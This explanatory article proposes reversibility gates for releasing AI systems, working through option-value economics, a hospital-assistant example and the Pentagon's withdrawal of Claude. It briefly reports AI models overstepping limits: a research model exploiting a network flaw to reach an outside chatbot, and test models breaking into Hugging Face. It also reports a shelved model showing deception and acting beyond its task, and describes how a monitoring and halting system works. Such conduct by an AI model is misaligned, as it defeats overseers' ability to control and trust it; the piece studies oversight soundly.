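# Reversibility metrics as release gates for AI systems

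## What a reversibility gate is and what it measures

A reversibility gate is a rule that lets a developer release an AI system, or release it more widely, only after showing that it could still withdraw the system without unacceptable harm or expense. Withdrawal means ending the use of a deployed system, whether or not anyone can undo its effects. The gate concerns how the people and organisations around the system would fare if it went away, whereas most AI safety tests examine what a system can do, how it behaves and how easily people can misuse it. The case for a gate rests on option value, the economic term for the value of being able to change a decision after learning more. As of December 2026, the gate is a proposal, and developers appear to decide releases on other grounds.

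Suppose a developer sells a group of ten hospitals an assistant that writes clinical notes from recorded consultations and sorts arriving emergency patients by urgency. Two thousand clinicians use it. After a year, a doctor notices that it ranks one kind of chest pain too low, and the group wants to remove it. For the release to count as reversible, the hospitals must be able to switch the assistant off, have people sort patients that same evening, keep getting notes written, and find and help the patients it ranked too low.

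### Halting, withdrawing and undoing

People use "reversal" for three different things. Halting the model means it stops producing output. Withdrawing the service means the hospitals stop using the assistant and a fallback takes over its work. The fallback may be staff, software or a rival model. Undoing the effects means correcting what the assistant did while it ran. Effects that outlast the withdrawal are called residual effects.

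The clearest published figure for halting comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism. A monitor sends Control Room the identifier of a suspect job. When that job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check, and OpenAI is working to remove it.

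Those seconds are counted from the order to stop, but a real incident begins earlier. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes after that, and the job stopped two and a half hours later. Any figure for how long it takes to stop a system has to include the time spent detecting the problem and deciding to act. Control Room also covers only research jobs, and OpenAI has separate takedown and emergency arrangements for its public services, as 凤凰网 reports.

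A fast halt would not be enough for the hospitals. If the assistant stopped on a busy evening and nobody was ready to sort patients, the halt itself would do harm. Control Room cuts off model output by default whenever the control system fails, which is prudent in a research cluster. In an emergency department, the same default would leave patients unsorted. A plan for withdrawal therefore has to start from a service floor, the minimum useful service that must continue while the hospitals restrict or withdraw the system. Here the floor might be that a nurse sees every arriving patient within fifteen minutes.

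### One action and a whole deployment

Research on AI agents, systems that act through software tools, uses reversibility in a narrower sense, to mean whether anyone can take back a single action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades actions from R0 to R4. R0 is for read-only actions. R1 requires that the earlier state can be restored exactly, and R2 allows a limited difference that the responsible actor accepts. If a tool has only generic labels, the scheme grades its destructive operations inside a closed system as R3. R4 covers deliberately sending content to outsiders and any action the classifier does not recognise.

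In this scheme, exact restoration requires that a complete record of the earlier state exists, that the actor can already write it back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Deleting a private file can meet these conditions if a copy exists, but sending a message cannot, because deleting it later does not make its readers forget it. Waghmare and Sufi's registry lists 203 tools graded above R0, 115 of them at R4. These grades are drafts. When Sufi rated 148 tools with AI help, only 75 ratings matched the registry, and 67 of the others were higher.

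In the experiments with files, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but also deleted whatever a colleague had legitimately added since. In a patient's record, restoring the version from before the assistant's note would also delete a nurse's entry from later that afternoon.

The grades of individual actions do not determine the grade of the deployment. Every note the assistant writes might be R1, but the hospitals might still be unable to stop using the assistant because they no longer employ enough people to write notes and sort patients. Conversely, a hospital can end a one-ward pilot overnight, even if a patient whom the assistant misjudged has already gone home with a heart attack.

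### Four metrics for the hospital assistant

A reversibility metric is a number or grade for how fully, how quickly and at what cost people could withdraw a deployment. There are four obvious candidates, shown below with illustrative figures.

Time to withdraw is the interval from the first alarm to the moment when the last site has stopped using the system with its service floor intact. For each hospital $i$ it is the sum of the times for deciding, halting and handing over, and the slowest hospital sets the result:

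$$T = \max_i \,(t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{halt}} + t_{\text{hand over},\,i})$$

Suppose it takes a day to decide to withdraw the assistant and a minute to halt it. Eight hospitals can hand over to their staff in two days. The other two have cut their triage posts and need 30 days to hire. The right figure to report is 31 days, not the average of under nine, because the group cannot do without the assistant until all ten hospitals have staff to take over.

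The share of users with a tested fallback depends heavily on what counts as tested. Written plans for working without the assistant cover 1,600 of the 2,000 clinicians, or 80%. A withdrawal drill is a stricter test, in which the hospital switches the assistant off for some users and they work with the fallback instead. If 500 clinicians have been through a drill and 400 of them stayed at or above the service floor, the share is 400 out of 2,000, or 20%. The 1,500 who never took part may also have good fallbacks, but no drill has tested them.

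Reversal cost is everything lost or spent in withdrawing the system, including the service that users go without. Without the assistant, each clinician spends an extra half-hour per shift on notes, a total of 20,000 hours over the 20 shifts in the first month. If the hospitals cover half of those hours with overtime at $80 an hour, they spend $800,000. The other 10,000 hours are taken from 20,000 half-hour appointments, a loss of $1.2 million if the group values each at $60. Temporary triage nurses add $400,000, which brings the total for the month to $2.4 million. Charging all 20,000 hours as overtime and then adding the lost appointments would count 10,000 hours twice. The value of an appointment and the one-month cut-off are both judgements, and a developer and a hospital might well choose differently. Entrenchment is the growth of reversal cost as people and organisations come to depend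 on the system.

Residual effects are the hardest to put a number on. One approach is to list the kinds of effect, estimate the number of cases $n$ of each kind, and weight them by severity $s$ and duration $d$:

$$E = \sum_k n_k \, s_k \, d_k$$

One kind of effect the assistant has is a faulty note. It has left 300,000 notes in patients' records. Reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 and find a clinically important error in ten, which implies about 3,000 faulty notes in total, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1,500 to 5,500. The hospitals can correct the ones they find. But if another doctor has already prescribed a drug based on a faulty note, correcting the note fixes the record without helping the patient. A sample of notes would miss diffuse effects, which are residual effects that are small for each person but spread over many people, such as junior doctors becoming less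 used to taking a history unaided.

### The parts of a gate

A metric becomes a gate only with a threshold, an agreed standard of evidence, somebody with the power to refuse, and a date for measuring again. For the hospital assistant these might be:

| Part | Hospital assistant |
|---|---|
| Metric | Time to withdraw, at the slowest hospital |
| Threshold | Seven days |
| Evidence | A withdrawal drill at every hospital in the past six months, with an outside observer |
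| Decision-maker | The hospital group's safety board |
| Recheck | Before each new hospital joins, and every six months |

Suppose the developer wants to add an eleventh hospital. The assistant fails the gate because its figure is 31 days and the limit is seven. A blocking gate stops the expansion until the figure comes down. A gate that only adds conditions lets the expansion go ahead but might require the two unprepared hospitals to rehire triage nurses and pass a drill within three months. The table includes an outside observer because a developer that runs its own drills can pick the quietest ward.

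The recheck addresses a problem that David Collingridge set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, applies to the metrics too. The assistant passes easily on launch day, because every triage nurse is still in post and nobody has forgotten how to write a note, but that pass is almost worthless as evidence about the hospitals two years later. A gate can keep the technology easy to change until its effects show, but only if it operates at each expansion. It does not make those effects easier to foresee. Collingridge similarly recommended flexible designs, introduced in steps small enough to learn from.

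### What developers gate on now

Existing release gates concern dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. After AI companies made voluntary commitments in July 2023, the UK government issued guidance describing the pattern, in which companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each one, and are prepared to pause development or deployment if the mitigations are not in place.

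OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies that pattern to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in an area needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with the nonprofit's control of OpenAI.

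The framework does keep a criterion that sounds like irreversibility. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five tests, the last of which is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or no feasible measure can remedy it. The harm in question is catastrophic, on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI uses this test to choose which dangers to measure, not to judge whether users could give a model up. The test excludes harm that builds up slowly and has a remedy. The hospital assistant would fall well short of meeting it, however dependent the hospitals had become.

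That text dates from April 2025 and still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. A month earlier, OpenAI models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No finished replacement appears to be public.

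Under these rules, OpenAI has added conditions to one release and blocked another. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which meant it needed stronger safeguards. Given the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, has the same rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its task without checking back. The reasons Ray gives do not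 include the difficulty of withdrawing the model later, although OpenAI did stop it when that was easiest, before anyone relied on it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the closest structure to a reversibility gate. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to a wider stage, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports. Each move would be a natural point to recheck reversibility, but the reviews instead cover whether the model follows intended behaviour, whether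 monitors can detect unsafe actions and how well the protections against misuse work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also presents an aspiration to support training runs with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. A safety case could include an argument about withdrawal, but the initial guidelines deal with technical safeguards, operational practice and the investigation of incidents.

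Government guidance on software comes a little closer. The Australian government's *Statement 36* advises agencies to plan an AI system's rollback along with its rollout, to return automatically to the last stable version after certain predefined failures, and to let people decide how to handle other failures. Rolling back would help the hospitals if last month's version ranked chest pain correctly, but they would still depend on the assistant as much as before.

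No AI developer appears to make release depend on the reversibility of the deployment itself. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, whose published criteria concern capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. For other developers, the claim is based on the lack of a known example, which is weaker evidence than a survey of all their frameworks would be. Regulators in some other fields have made reversibility a condition of approval.

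## Why being able to withdraw a system is worth paying for

Keeping a deployment reversible costs money. To be able to withdraw its assistant within days, the hospital group would have to keep employing triage nurses it hardly needs while the assistant is working, and interrupt the assistant's work for drills. In the 1970s, economists studying decisions about land worked out when such an expense is justified.

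### The argument from wild land

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considered a redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to loggers, as Sunstein recounts in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forest. Both papers concluded that planners make irreversible choices too often if they treat an uncertain future benefit as certain to equal its average.

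Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the argument for a tract of wild land over two periods. Development is irreversible, so land built on in the first period stays built on in the second. The planner knows what development would yield now, but learns what the built or untouched land would be worth later only between the first decision and the second. Developing the land does not affect what the planner learns. Fisher and Hanemann call this "a very important assumption", and it fits their case. If a wild plant has medical uses, researchers will discover them by studying the plant, and clearing its habitat would teach them nothing.

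A planner who preserves the land can wait for the news and then choose the better use. A planner who expects no news has to choose on averages. If $P$ is the later benefit of preserving the land and $D$ the later benefit of developing it, the option value is the difference between what these two planners can expect:

$$OV = E[\max(P, D)] - \max(E[P],\, E[D]) \ge 0$$

Being able to see the outcome before choosing cannot have negative value, because the planner can always make the choice they would have made without seeing it. This holds even if the planner does not dislike risk.

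In a partly hypothetical example, Fisher and Hanemann valued a remote mountain tract in Mexico where a wild perennial relative of corn had been found. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving the tract would ever pay and a 90% chance that developing it would. The future benefits of development averaged $3.111 billion, against $0.763 billion for preservation. Even so, keeping the choice open was worth $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop the tract only if the present-period benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

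Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies similar reasoning to firms. A firm that builds a factory cannot recover the cost, and it gives up the chance to see next year's prices before deciding. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) proved that the firm's option value has the same form as the land planner's. The right to postpone is valuable only if waiting brings information and the decision-maker is still free to act on it, and either condition can fail with an AI system.

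Fisher and Hanemann's proof covers an all-or-nothing choice, but a developer can release a system to 5% of users. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* suggests that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised. The effect fails, however, if people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### A release over two periods

Suppose an AI system earns 100 in each of two periods. It has a flaw with probability 0.1. If a flawed system is still running in the second period, it earns nothing and causes a loss of 1,500. Withdrawing it after the first period costs 50 and prevents that loss. For now, assume that a developer who can withdraw the system always spots the flaw in time.

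| Choice in the first period | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release with no way to withdraw | 100 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,500 | 40 |
| Wait, if waiting reveals the flaw | 0.9 × 100 | 90 |
| Wait, if only use reveals the flaw | No release in either period | 0 |
| Release with a way to withdraw | 100 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 | 185 |

A developer who has waited and learned nothing faces the same odds as before, but has only one period of earnings left. Releasing then would be worth 90 − 150 = −60, so the developer does better by never releasing, which is worth zero.

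Arrow and Fisher's option value is the gap between the two kinds of waiting, which here is 90. The value of information is only 50, because without the news the developer's best choice would be the irreversible release, worth 40, and the news raises the best available result to 90. Fisher and Hanemann show that option value is always at least as large as the value of information, because option value assumes the decision-maker has kept the choice open.

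The whole 90 disappears if people can discover the flaw only by using the system. This is a serious difficulty in applying the forest argument to AI. Developers can find some flaws by testing before release, but the doctor in the hospital example noticed the chest-pain error only after a year of real patients. Climate economists have met the same problem. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) cites work by Kelly and Kolstad in which researchers learn more about the damage when greenhouse gas concentrations are higher, so the ability to learn can justify larger emissions now. When people learn mainly from use, the argument favors releasing the system in a form they can withdraw over waiting.

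The worth of that form follows from the same arithmetic. Let $b$ be the earnings per period, $p$ the chance of a flaw, $L$ the loss it causes and $c$ the cost of withdrawal. Let $q$ be the chance that, if there is a flaw, somebody notices it in time and acts on it. Then

$$V_{\text{irreversible}} = b + (1-p)\,b - pL$$

$$V_{\text{reversible}} = b + (1-p)\,b - p\,[\,qc + (1-q)L\,]$$

and subtracting one from the other leaves

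$$V_{\text{reversible}} - V_{\text{irreversible}} = p\,q\,(L - c)$$

The earnings cancel out. Reversibility is worth the chance of a flaw, times the chance of catching it, times the saving from withdrawal. If withdrawal would cost more than the flaw, nobody would withdraw and the value is zero. In the example, $q$ is 1 and reversibility is worth 0.1 × 1,450 = 145. The value falls in proportion to $q$:

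| Chance that someone notices and acts | Value of reversibility | Value of the reversible release |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 145 | 185 |
| 0.4 | 58 | 98 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 69 |

If keeping its fallback in place costs 60, a hospital group should pay for it when $q$ is 1 but not when $q$ is 0.4. Spending on detection can therefore matter as much as spending on the fallback, and each is worth little without the other. If waiting would reveal the flaw, the developer also has the option of waiting, which is worth 90 and beats the reversible release whenever $q$ is below about 0.34.

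Faster withdrawal also makes reversibility worth more. Suppose the loss of 1,500 builds up evenly over the 60 days after the first alarm, and somebody always raises that alarm. Withdrawing in 31 days, the time the slowest hospitals need, avoids 725 of the loss and makes reversibility worth 67.5. Withdrawing within the seven-day limit avoids 1,325 and makes it worth 127.5. The group could therefore justify spending up to 60 to cut the withdrawal time from 31 days to seven.

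### Learning from a pilot

A pilot lets a developer learn from use without exposing everyone to the system. Suppose the developer runs the system for a tenth of its users in the first period, earning 10, and can end the pilot for 5. If the pilot is certain to reveal any flaw, the plan is worth 10 + 90 − 0.5 = 99.5, even if the full release that follows can never be withdrawn. If the pilot has only a 40% chance of revealing the flaw, expanding after a pilot that reveals nothing has an expected gain of zero, because the expected loss of 0.06 × 1,500 = 90 cancels the expected earnings of 90. A developer that cannot withdraw the full release therefore needs a pilot with a better than 40% chance of revealing the flaw.

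Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, recommends pilots for a different reason. In Tewari's model, a firm chooses whether to deploy an AI system, run a pilot or wait, without knowing how much the technology will improve. Deployment has a sunk cost, and the installed system captures only part of any later improvement. A pilot gives up the earnings of full deployment but builds skills that the firm can use if it deploys later.

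In one of Tewari's illustrative cases, the level of the technology is expected to rise from 1 to 1.8. If the installed system gains a fifth of that improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deployment −0.098. If it gains four-fifths, deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Faster progress can therefore make a firm more interested in AI but less willing to commit to today's version, unless the parts are easy to replace. The pilot beats waiting only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs, which rules out even a polished demonstration if it teaches the firm nothing reusable.

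Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that may have investments in the field. The figures are illustrations, not estimates. The model assumes that a pilot's lessons are certain and that replaceable parts cost nothing. It also leaves out hidden flaws and harm to outsiders, so it cannot show how large a pilot must be to expose a dangerous error. Tewari's most useful advice for a release gate is that a firm should state in advance which observation will lead it to deploy the system and which will lead it to end the pilot.

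### Someone has to notice the flaw and be able to act

The value $q$ is the chance that every step between a flaw and a withdrawal succeeds. Suppose staff notice 80% of serious flaws in time, and somebody with authority acts on half of those. Then $q$ is 0.4 and reversibility is worth 58. If a workable fallback is ready in only half of the cases where somebody acts, $q$ falls to 0.2 and the value to 29. These chances are invented, but each step can fail in ways that are easy to recognise.

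*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) examines those links in a review of research on AI sovereignty, the control that states and other institutions have over the AI they rely on. People may never record the relevant experience, or their records may never reach anyone who makes decisions. Suppliers invoke trade secrets to prevent inspection, and employees who fear for their jobs keep quiet. A lack of complaints can therefore result from a bad reporting system as easily as from a good product. The review is conceptual and gives no detection rates, so a developer that wants to claim a high $q$ would have to produce its own.

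Tran imagines two hospitals that have bought AI systems. At the first, an oversight committee can order the hospital to suspend the system, but there is no safe fallback. Suspension may therefore harm more patients than the flaw does, in which case $c$ exceeds $L$ and the committee's power is worth nothing. The second hospital could switch to a different system with little technical difficulty, so $c$ is low, but $q$ is close to zero because no responsible body has to consider a well-founded complaint. A metric based on the technical difficulty of switching would rate the second hospital highly, although it might run a faulty system for years.

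Tran considers a tested migration, a funded plan for continuing the service and staff who still have the necessary skills to be stronger evidence of a workable alternative than a list of other suppliers or a contractual right to leave. Maintaining alternatives may reduce efficiency in the short run, and Tran accepts that an institution cannot remove every dependency.

Somebody with authority and a fallback must also be willing to use them. Suppose the developer makes the decision and pays the 50 for withdrawal, while patients bear 98% of the loss. The developer's share of the loss is only 30, so it saves money by leaving the system on, even though withdrawal would save 1,450 overall. Tran considers an official who knows the adverse evidence and chooses not to respond, and proposes that reviewers examine whether the official recorded reasons that others can check. A stronger remedy is for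 the gate to assign the decision to somebody who answers for both the patients' losses and the developer's costs.

Both $q$ and $c$ can change after launch. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, describe how organisations cut staff, let their procedures for exceptions decay and build other software around the machine's output. People who approve a machine's proposals under time pressure may keep their formal authority long after losing real control. If $c$ rises from 50 to 800 while $q$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the value of reversibility drops from 58 to 14, which illustrates the Collingridge dilemma.

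### Irreversible losses on both sides

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein points out that time can't be reversed, so nobody can recover what is lost by delaying oil drilling for five years. Precautions can be just as permanent. The OECD gives the example of equipment with only one use, which its owner can't readily convert if the precaution proves unnecessary.

Pindyck describes two ways people could come to regret a pollution policy. If pollution lasts for decades and turns out to be worse than expected, they will wish they had emitted less. If the equipment for reducing pollution lasts for decades and the damage turns out to be mild, they will wish they had bought less equipment. People therefore have a reason to be cautious in case the damage is severe, but also a reason not to sink money into precautions in case it is mild.

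Both regrets can arise with an AI release. In the two-period example, a developer that waits to see whether the system has a flaw gives up 100 of first-period earnings and avoids an expected loss of 150, so waiting is better than an irreversible release. If the system earned 200 per period, the irreversible release would be worth 230 and waiting only 180. The two options are worth the same when one period's earnings equal $pL$, here 150. Money spent on a fallback is also wasted in the nine cases out of ten where there is no flaw, so the fallback must cost less than $pq(L-c)$.

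Climate research has compared the two sides most closely, and has often found that the sunk costs of precaution affect policy more than irreversible damage does. Pindyck reports that Kolstad (1996) added uncertainty and learning to an established model of the climate and the economy, and found that only the irreversibility of investment in cutting emissions affected policy. Warming in that model was slow enough that planners could cut emissions a little more later. Pindyck's own models produced a similar result, because adopting a policy committed society to a future path of reductions at a large sunk cost, while a short delay added only a short period's emissions. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, agrees that sunk costs often have the larger effect, and re-examines that result for damage that becomes irreversible past an avoidable tipping point.

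The possibility of catastrophe can reverse this result. In a model by Clarke and Reed that Pindyck summarises, people should pollute less if the chance of catastrophe rises steeply enough with the amount of pollution. If the chance is the same however much they pollute, they should pollute more and enjoy the benefits while they can. Pindyck notes that studies of this kind largely assume catastrophes rather than infer them from evidence.

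For AI, these results favour delaying whichever step is harder to undo. Suppose a hospital wants to try the note-writing function on one ward, where errors build up slowly and staff can stop using it within an afternoon. Hiring a permanent reserve of typists beforehand would be the less reversible step, so the hospital should probably start without them. If the developer wants to put the triage function into every hospital in a country, the release is harder to undo than a few months of waiting. The case for waiting is stronger if harm would arrive faster than anyone could withdraw the system, or if the chance of a very large loss grows with the number of users. It is weaker if a rival is about to sell the same system to the same hospitals, because those hospitals would then face the same danger anyway.

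Sunstein reaches a similar position on climate policy. Waiting to learn more makes sense only if people lose little by it, and in 2008 he thought the likely damage from warming justified large, unrecoverable investments. He also identifies a kind of irreversibility that option value does not capture. People who object to the extinction of a species mean that something unique has been lost, and they do not regard that loss as equal to a sum of money. The same is true of a patient's death. The formula can include a death in $L$ only after somebody has put it on the same scale as hours saved on paperwork, and a gate's designers should make that judgement openly.

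### Certified rollback and limits on authority

Regulators could encourage reversibility by certifying it. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, derives such a proposal from a model of a firm that improves its product in two ways. A patch is cheap and easy to reverse. A pivot, such as a new base model, costs more and is harder to undo. The firm may also have debts. If it defaults, another company takes it over and has to pay to reset the system. Buhai proves a limit on how much value the debt can destroy:

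$$\text{value lost} \le E\!\left[e^{-r(T-t)}\,\varphi_{\max}\right]$$

Here $\varphi_{\max}$ is the cost to the new owner of the more expensive reset, $T$ is the time of default, $t$ is the present and $r$ is the discount rate. If that reset becomes cheaper at takeover, the limit falls. Buhai therefore proposes that an authority certify developers' ability to roll back changes in a way outsiders can audit. A certified developer would save earlier versions, be able to switch off features separately and introduce changes to a few users first.

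Buhai also warns about "certification without teeth". A label is useful only if it is based on operational tests, such as measuring rollback time, that predict lower switching costs. If $\varphi_{\max}$ stays the same after certification, so does the limit. Similarly, a certificate raises $pq(L-c)$ only if it leads someone to catch more flaws or withdraw the system at lower cost.

Buhai's measure of welfare counts only the firm and its buyers, so it excludes harm to patients. In the model, lenders and developers have a commercial reason to want rollback, which could help a gate win support, but the model does not estimate what rollback is worth for safety. Its switching cost also falls on the company that takes over the developer, so a developer could lower that cost and earn its certificate without making the hospitals any less dependent. Buhai also favours short, announced periods around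 major changes when the firm would publish no performance or safety results, but a gate's decision-maker would need those results then. Buhai proposes ways to test the model against firms' release notes and safety reports, but leaves the testing to later work.

Shu and Wei go further and make irreversibility the centre of AI safety. They think it unrealistic to prove that an advanced system will always behave correctly, and would instead prevent any single system from causing irreversible harm. Part of their reasoning is that small risks add up. If each action has a chance $p_a$ of contributing to an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in $N$ actions is

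$$1 - (1 - p_a)^N$$

If each action has a one in 10,000 risk of error, the chance of at least one error over 10,000 actions is about 63%. A developer that reports a tiny error rate per action may therefore still be releasing a system with a high $p$.

Shu and Wei propose three boundaries for AI systems. The systems should have no authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse, no direct control of critical resources such as weapons or energy systems, and no ability to expand their own powers faster than a small fixed rate without outside approval. Their main theorem is that a human institution will keep more control than any AI system as long as all three boundaries hold. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, since the boundaries already reserve the decisive powers for people. Shu and Wei acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the model, and that finding the point at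 which human oversight becomes a formality would require studies of particular sectors.

A system can stay within all three boundaries and still be hard to withdraw. The hospital assistant only recommends an order of urgency, and a doctor decides about each patient. The assistant controls no critical resources and cannot extend its own permissions, yet two of the ten hospitals could not quickly do without it.

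## What happened when useful AI systems were withdrawn

The hospitals that could not quickly do without the assistant were the ones that had given it the most work. This suggests an objection to any reversibility gate. People reorganise their work around a useful system and lose more when it is withdrawn, so a gate that requires withdrawal to be easy would mostly block the systems worth having. Since 2023, governments and companies have withdrawn several valued AI systems for reasons unrelated to a reversibility gate. These withdrawals allow a rough test of whether more useful systems are also more entrenched.

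| System | Notice | What happened | Alternative at hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | None | Service returned after four weeks | Other AI tools, and ways round the block |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | Paying users got it back within days | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | About two weeks | Retired on schedule | Newer OpenAI models |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Six months | Reported complete after about seven | Models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and others |
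| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Almost none | Access began to return after under three weeks | Less powerful Claude models |

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model available in the US military's classified systems, through a partnership with the data company Palantir. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available only on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The military used Claude mainly to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them. Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting.

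Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that, during the negotiations, an official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications.

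At the end of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The company was formally designated a supply-chain risk in the first days of March. In a memo dated 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told commanders and contractors to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with "no viable alternative". Commanders therefore had to look for a fallback after they were ordered to remove Claude, though a reversibility gate would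 have required one before it was deployed.

Many users did not want to give up Claude. In March, Reuters spoke to Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors who considered it better than its rivals, in a report carried by Air Force Times. Some users delayed complying, and others prepared to return to Claude once the dispute was settled. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to slow the phase-out, anticipating an agreement before the deadline. Part of the resistance therefore came from a belief that the withdrawal would not last, rather than from an inability to work without the model. Some staff who complied went back to querying large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, and developers expected to lose the agents they had built to sift through data.

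Outsiders expected replacing Claude to take far longer than six months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months where a new system replaces an existing one. The next day, Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) attributed the 18-month figure to users inside the department and applied it to the whole replacement. Several of Capacity's sentences match the Reuters text almost word for word, so the figure probably comes from Saunders's estimate, which covered only certification.

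A source close to Palantir told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that installing another model was quick. Replacing everything that people had attached to Claude took longer. Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of Reuters' sources expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of its software. Each replacement also needed security approval, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Kahn also worried that operators, who had learned which of Claude's answers needed a second look, might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

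Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products. But within about a week of Hegseth's announcement, ten start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. On 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the corps would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

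The Pentagon had meanwhile started testing rival AI models with 25 "power users" in five regional commands. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports that, in early results, different models gave different answers to the same prompt, and users got more out of each model by adjusting their prompts to suit it. Some users had expected to prefer Claude, but they objected less to the alternatives than officials had feared. This account comes from one anonymous official, who gave no scores and whose department had already decided to switch.

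The Pentagon brought in new suppliers in two steps. On 1 May, it signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). On 31 August, two days before the deadline, Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, estimated that "about 90%" had moved and expected to finish by the end of the month, but he did not say whether the figure referred to systems, users or volume of work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

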